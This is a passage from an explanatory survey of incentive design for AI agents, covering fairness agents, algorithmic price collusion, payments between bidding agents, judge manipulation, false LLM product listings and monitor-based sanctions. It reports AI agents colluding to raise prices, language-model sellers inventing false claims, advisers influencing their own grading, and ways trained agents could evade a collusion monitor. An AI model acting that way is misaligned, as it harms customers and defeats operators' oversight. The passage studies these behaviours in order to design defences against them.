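Fixed agents can have more influence if they also change which behaviour earns the most. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a receiver either 50% or 10% of a sum, and neither gets anything if the receiver rejects the offer. Lenient receivers accept both offers, while strict ones accept only 50%. The model has 100 people in each role, who copy others in the same role, including AI agents. Without AI agents, once selection is moderately strong, the population is almost always unfair, meaning that proposers make low offers and receivers are lenient.

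Song and colleagues compared three types of AI agent. The two "Samaritan" types always make fair offers or always reject unfair ones. The third, a discriminating proposer, offers 50% to strict receivers and 10% to lenient ones. When selection is weak, a single strict receiver is enough to make people in both roles fair. When it is very strong (*β* = 100), the three types differ greatly:

| Fixed agents | Number needed for fairness under strong selection |
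|---|---|
| Proposers that always offer 50% | No number works |
| Receivers that reject low offers | About 58 |
| Discriminating proposers | About 8 |

Unconditionally fair proposers fail because they pay strict and lenient receivers the same, so people have no reason to become strict and low offers remain profitable. Discriminating proposers reward people for being strict, and strict receivers make low offers less profitable.

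These numbers describe where the population spends most of its time in the very long run, when random changes are rare. They don't show how quickly an unfair population would become fair. By the model's payoff formulas, if all the people start out unfair, low offers earn more unless there are more than 80 strict AI receivers, and leniency earns more unless there are more than 25 discriminating proposers. A designer who wants selection to push such a population towards fairness from the start would therefore need considerably more agents than the table lists.

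The discriminating proposers also know every receiver's threshold in advance. Song and colleagues acknowledge that real agents would make mistakes, but didn't test how many the method can tolerate. Across a wide range of offers, selection strengths and numbers of agents, discriminating proposers led to almost complete fairness in about 50% of cases, compared with 88% for the Samaritan types. However, the Samaritan tests combined fixed agents in both roles, so they often included more fixed agents.

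### What fixed agents cost and when they can leave

In groups of four, an agent that always contributes costs its operator 0.5 per round, while everyone else benefits. Strict receivers cost more during the transition, because each rejection destroys the whole sum. If 58 of them join 100 lenient people while all offers are still low, 37% of the money is lost. Discriminating proposers avoid this loss, but they make low offers to anyone who would accept one, which an operator may find hard to justify.

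Song and colleagues do not model the cost of building and running the agents, but they warn that it could reduce overall welfare even if fairness improves. *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (2026) also describes the cost of interventions as often overlooked. Even 58 agents are a lot for a population with 100 people in each role, and a fine might be cheaper for an operator with many thousands of users.

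Whether the designer's agents can leave later depends on what users earn without them. In the one-round public goods game, the agents have to stay permanently, because without them the number of contributors starts to fall as soon as any keepers appear. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the designer can withdraw its agents once conditional cooperators make up more than a quarter of the remaining population. Selection then continues to favor cooperation, at least until unconditional cooperators become too common.

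The ultimatum game needs longer supervision. Once all offers are fair, strict and lenient receivers earn the same, so leniency can spread by chance after the AI agents have left. Low offers become profitable again when more than 56% of receivers are lenient. An operator withdrawing its agents should therefore do so gradually, periodically test how many receivers would accept a low offer, and bring the agents back before that share nears 56%.

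## When agents collude or game the rules

Most of the guarantees so far cover agents that act alone, and agents that lie together can defeat them, as in the server upgrade decision. Agents collude when they gain together at the expense of the designer or of outsiders such as customers. Agents that learn can start colluding because it earns them more. A single agent can also learn to exploit a rule, especially one that the designer keeps adjusting in response to what agents do.

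### Pricing programs that learn to punish

Economists have studied collusion between programs mainly in pricing, mostly using programs that learn by Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from setting each possible price in each situation. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it just set a small step towards the profit it received plus the discounted value of its best option in the new situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one.

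*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied pricing programs that competed repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate. They also learned to punish price cuts, which nobody had programmed them to do. If one program cut its price, its rivals cut theirs too, and all of them then gradually returned to high prices. This also happened with unequal costs, unequal demand and different numbers of firms. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models also reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

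Punishment deters price cuts only if rivals notice them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent sees every defection, cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If two sellers face the same payoffs but notice each undercut only with probability *d*, keeping the price high is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 1/(1 + *d*), which is 80% if they notice a quarter of the undercuts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that collusion between language models likewise requires more patience when they have unequal access to market data, because the less informed agent can't credibly threaten to punish what it doesn't see.

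### High prices without punishment

As *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) notes, many economists count behavior as collusion only if it involves threats of retaliation. But prices can also rise because sellers misread their own data.

In a simple example, two sellers have no costs, and each sells 10 − 2*p* + *r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. If each responds optimally to the other, both charge 3.33, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 5. But suppose each seller estimates demand from its own past prices and ignores its rival's. If the rival's price tends to rise by *s* whenever its own rises by 1, a seller sees its sales fall by only 2 − *s* and underestimates how sensitive customers are to its price. Prices then settle at 10/(3 − *s*), which is 4 for *s* = 0.5 and the monopoly price of 5 for *s* = 1.

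In earlier studies, sellers' prices became correlated only through an outside cause, such as sellers experimenting with new prices at the same time. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that the correlation can arise without such a cause, even if each seller experiments independently. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners also get stuck at high prices with positive probability, and that this can last forever. A regulator who forces one program to cut its price and watches for retaliation may find none.

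US law generally doesn't prohibit pricing algorithms from reaching high prices without an agreement. One case that did involve an agreement was that of poster sellers on Amazon, who agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites the opposing argument that high prices harm consumers whatever algorithm produces them. A marketplace operator writes its own rules, so it can act on that argument without waiting for the law to change.

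### How common is it?

The simulations may exaggerate the danger. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes studies in which Q-learners that explored enough didn't collude, and one in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market. It also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning much for pricing.

Evidence from real markets is harder to dismiss. *Learning to Charge More* cites a 2024 study of filling stations, which found that pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. If the software had raised margins just by setting better prices, stations without competitors should have gained too.

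More exploration is also unlikely to prevent collusion if the programs' owners decide how much their programs explore. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) analyses two owners who each choose an exploration rate for their own Q-learner. In every equilibrium, both earn more than they would in the competitive outcome, whether the game is price competition, the prisoner's dilemma, or a first- or second-price auction. In simulations, the owners chose more exploration than was best for them jointly, but not enough to remove the collusion.

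### When agents can pay their rivals

Agents can collude more directly if they can pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies owners who decide in advance what their agents will pay other agents for each outcome. The agents are no-regret learners that then play many rounds and count these payments in their earnings.

Return to the three assistants that value a computing slot at 10, 7 and 4. With honest bids in a second-price auction, the first one wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Its owner can do much better by giving it two payment rules:

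- Whenever it bids exactly 10, it pays 0.25 to each rival that bids 0.
- Whenever it bids anything else, it pays its rivals a ruinous sum, say 100 in total.

The agents then learn as follows:

1. For the first agent, any bid other than 10 costs 100, so bidding 10 becomes its dominant strategy. The threat against its own agent is how the owner commits to that bid.
2. A rival that outbids it would have to pay at least 10 for something worth 7 or 4. A losing bid above 0 earns nothing, while a bid of 0 earns 0.25, so both rivals learn to bid 0.
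3. The first agent wins every round at the second-highest bid, which is 0. Its owner gains 9.5 per round instead of 3, and each rival gains 0.25 instead of nothing.
4. The operator's revenue per round falls from 7 towards 0, apart from what it earned while the agents were still learning.

The rivals' owners can't do better by offering payments of their own, because to get the first agent to change its bid they would have to compensate it for most of the 100. The first owner already receives almost the full value of the slot, so it has at most 0.5 left to gain, and it would have even less left to gain if its payments to the rivals were smaller. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this works for any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ.

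The auction is still strategy-proof if agents care only about the slot and what they pay the operator for it. But that guarantee is weak for an agent that is sure to lose. An agent that values the slot at 7 and faces a constant bid of 10 earns nothing whether it bids 7 or 0, so a tiny payment is enough to change its bid.

In a first-price auction, collusion costs more because the winner pays its own bid. If two agents value the slot at 10 and 7, the first owner does best, among payments of this kind, by paying 3.5 whenever the rival bids 0. Under Kolumbus and colleagues' formulas, the first owner's average gain then rises from 3 to about 4.2 and the second's from 0 to 3.5, while the operator's revenue drops from 7 to about 1.5. The bidder with the lower value wins about a quarter of the rounds, which wastes some of the slot's value. These figures apply to a common class of no-regret learners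 that favour actions that have done well on average.

Payments between agents aren't always harmful. In Kolumbus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma example, one owner pays the other's agent to cooperate, which raises the owners' combined payoff from 2/3 to almost 2. In any game between two owners, both do at least as well in an equilibrium with payments as they would without payments. A ban on payments would therefore also prevent deals that harm nobody. The analysis assumes that owners know the game and keep their payment rules fixed while the agents learn, and it doesn't explain how owners would arrive at these rules. However, trading bots on blockchains already pay to have their transactions carried out first.

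### When today's bids set tomorrow's prices

An operator can limit such losses with a reserve price, a minimum below which it doesn't sell. With a reserve of 6, it would still earn 6 per round from the colluding assistants. But it has to choose the reserve, and past bids are the obvious guide.

That gives bidders a reason to hide what the slot is worth to them. Suppose two assistants value a weekly slot at 10 and 4, and each week the operator sets the reserve at 90% of the previous week's highest bid. If the first assistant bids 10 every week, it pays 4 in the first week and gains 6. The reserve then rises to 9, so it gains only 1 in each later week, for a total of 15 over ten weeks. If it bids 5 every week, it still pays 4 in the first week, but the reserve then stays at 4.5, and its total gain over the ten weeks is 55.5.

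An agent that looks only at the current week would still bid honestly, because honesty is its best choice for any given reserve. Its owner could tell it that the slot is worth 5.

The operator can remove this incentive by splitting bidders into two permanent groups that never compete with each other and using each group's bids to set the other's reserve price. No bidder then affects its own future price. An owner with agents in both groups could still influence the prices its agents pay, so the operator again has to verify who owns which agents.

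Learned auctions have a related weakness. In the designs that An and Du review, one neural network decides who gets what and another decides what they pay. Training rewards revenue and penalises the most that any bidder could gain by lying about its values. Since the training program can't try every lie, it searches for a profitable one by gradually changing the bids. The search can miss the best lie, so its result is a lower bound on what a bidder could gain. Stronger searches found profitable lies in some auctions that had looked honest during training.

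An alternative is to structure the network so that bidders can't gain by lying in the type of market it models. This restricts which auctions the network can represent, and the guarantee may fail if the real market differs from the model.

### When a report influences its own grade

Language models make it possible to pay agents for advice written in plain text. A model can read several agents' reports, choose a plan, judge afterwards how good each report was, and pay each agent accordingly. But a report meant to influence the choice of plan may also influence how the model later judges that report.

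*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes letting every report affect the decision, but basing each adviser's pay on evidence that its own report can't influence, such as hidden tests or later audits. If an agent recommends a way to migrate a server, the operator can use its report to choose the plan, then pay the agent according to how the migration went.

In practice, some influence on the evaluation may remain. Let *L* be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payment, and let *ε* be the most this influence can change the probability of any evaluation result. An honest report can then earn up to *Lε* less than it would without the influence, and a dishonest one up to *Lε* more, so the advantage of reporting honestly shrinks by at most 2*Lε*.

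Suppose payments range from 0 to 100, and an honest report would earn 15 more than the best lie under an uninfluenced evaluation. With *ε* = 5%, manipulation can remove at most 10 of this advantage, so honesty remains the best choice. If the adviser also gains 8 whenever the operator follows its bad advice, the remaining 5 are not enough to guarantee honesty. Doubling all payments restores the guarantee, because the advantage rises to 30, while the most that manipulation can remove (20) and the gain from bad advice (8) total only 28. But if *ε* is above 7.5%, higher pay never restores the guarantee, since it raises the reward for manipulating the judge in the same proportion as the reward for honesty.

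The operator then has to reduce the leakage itself. Basing a random half of the payments on an uninfluenced evaluation halves the effective *ε*. Della Penna proves that the bound can't be improved. He also proves that part of the loss comes from a judge's fixed bias, which an adviser can exploit by writing what the judge likes. Language-model judges are known to favour text they recognise as their own. The size of *ε* for a real judge is still an open empirical question.

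### Penalties based on complaints

Sometimes nobody can check the evidence. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate a marketplace in which language models write product listings. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80% of the claims the models added were false, even when the models were told to be honest. The platform sees only complaints, and satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake.

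Their rule lowers a seller's reputation each round by

*c*(1 + *λr*) · max(0, *D* − *τ*)

where *D* is the complaint rate, *τ* is a tolerated rate, *r* is the seller's reputation between 0 and 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. Tolerating a few complaints protects honest sellers, who kept all their sales under this rule but only 89% without the tolerance. The factor with *λ* makes penalties harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less and so complain less often. With the value that Yang and colleagues use, an excess complaint costs a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much reputation as one with no reputation.

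A seller that lies carefully can stay within the rule's limit of 7.5% complaints. If 30% of misled buyers and 5% of satisfied ones complain, a seller that misleads a tenth of its buyers has a complaint rate of exactly 3% + 4.5% = 7.5%. In the standard setting, such a seller could do little damage, with a harm rate of 2.3%, but the harm rate rises to 12.5% if mistaken complaints become four times as common.

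Yang and colleagues told language models to exploit the tolerance, but the models misjudged it. Between 47 and 77% of the claims they added were false, and the harm rate was 24 to 35%. The rule punished them by lowering their reputation, but their clumsy lies did more harm than skilful ones would have.

The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. False claims became much rarer only when Yang and colleagues added a note to a seller's prompt after its score fell, asking it to reconsider what might have hurt its sales. With a memory that kept this lesson for later rounds, the rate of false claims fell by 57 to 62 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and by 17 to 34 points for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A platform can't normally edit the prompts of other people's agents, and an owner who profits from false claims has little reason to add such a note. Without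 it, the platform has to rely on dishonest sellers losing sales.

### Fining firms that divide a market

Sanctions worked better against language models that divided a market between them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had two firms choose how much of two products to make in each round, with prices falling as total output rose. The study builds on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. The GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents couldn't communicate, but they quickly specialised, and in all ten runs each firm took over the product it could make more cheaply.

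Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in identical and mixed pairs under three conditions, with 90 runs per condition. In the first, agents faced no rules. In the second, their prompts contained principles forbidding collusion. In the third, a program monitored the market, issued warnings, imposed fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm for several rounds.

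| | No rules | Written principles | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% of runs | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Collusion was lower with sanctions in all six combinations of models. The written principles had no reliable effect, and identical GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more when given the principles. Mixing models from different vendors didn't reliably prevent collusion either.

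Reading the rules wasn't enough to make the agents comply. The program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. Its notices also told agents how to regain good standing, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice.

A more serious problem is that the study measures collusion by how unevenly the firms share each product and how far each firm specialises, compared with competitive play. The monitor tracks much the same things, and neither the measure nor the monitor shows whether customers pay too much.

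The numbers from Lin and colleagues' experiment show how much this can matter. A product's price is 100 minus half its total output, and a unit costs one firm 40 and the other 50, with the roles reversed for the other product. The table applies Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' definitions to four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Output per product (low-cost firm / high-cost firm) | Price | Each firm's profit | Level of collusion |
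|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 / 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | None |
| Division with high output | 80 / 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | Severe |
| Complete division | 60 / 0 | 70 | 1,800 | Severe |
| Joint cut in output | 38 / 22 | 70 | 1,580 | None |

Lin and colleagues' agents often settled near the 80/5 split, which counts as severe collusion even though customers pay less than under competition. Under the joint cut, customers pay 70 and both firms earn more, yet this doesn't count as collusion. The drop from 50% to 5.6% therefore shows that sanctions can stop language models from dividing a market, but not that customers benefited. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves may account for part of that.

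### Would trained agents still comply?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues prompted their agents but never trained them against the monitor. An agent trained to maximise profit after fines would have an incentive to look for something like the joint cut. The monitor also checks whether firms change output at the same time or produce suspiciously similar amounts. Two firms could avoid both signals by cutting output gradually while keeping roughly their competitive shares. They would still have to deter each other from raising output again, as Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to do with prices.

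The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they propose using the monitor's warnings and fines as a training signal. This training could teach agents to compete or to collude in ways the monitor doesn't catch, and the monitor's records would look equally clean in both cases.

The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce presented in 2020, is an early example of retraining agents as the rules change. In a simulated economy, agents learned to gather materials, trade and build houses, while a planner learned to set taxes. Each time the planner changed the taxes, the agents adapted, and the planner learned from the result. The planner's taxes achieved a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than a standard tax formula from economics.

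The agents also learned to game taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. If a schedule takes 40% of the first 10 units earned in a period and 10% of the rest, an agent that earns 10 in each of two periods pays 8, while one that earns 20 and then nothing pays 5. The planner could account for such tricks because it trained against them, but only if its simulated agents had found them. Similarly, the safety of a learned auction depends on how well the search finds profitable lies.

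An operator could test the Cournot monitor in a similar way, by fixing its rules, training new agents to seek profit under them, and then checking what customers pay. The rules must not use the price, since agents would then learn to manage it too.
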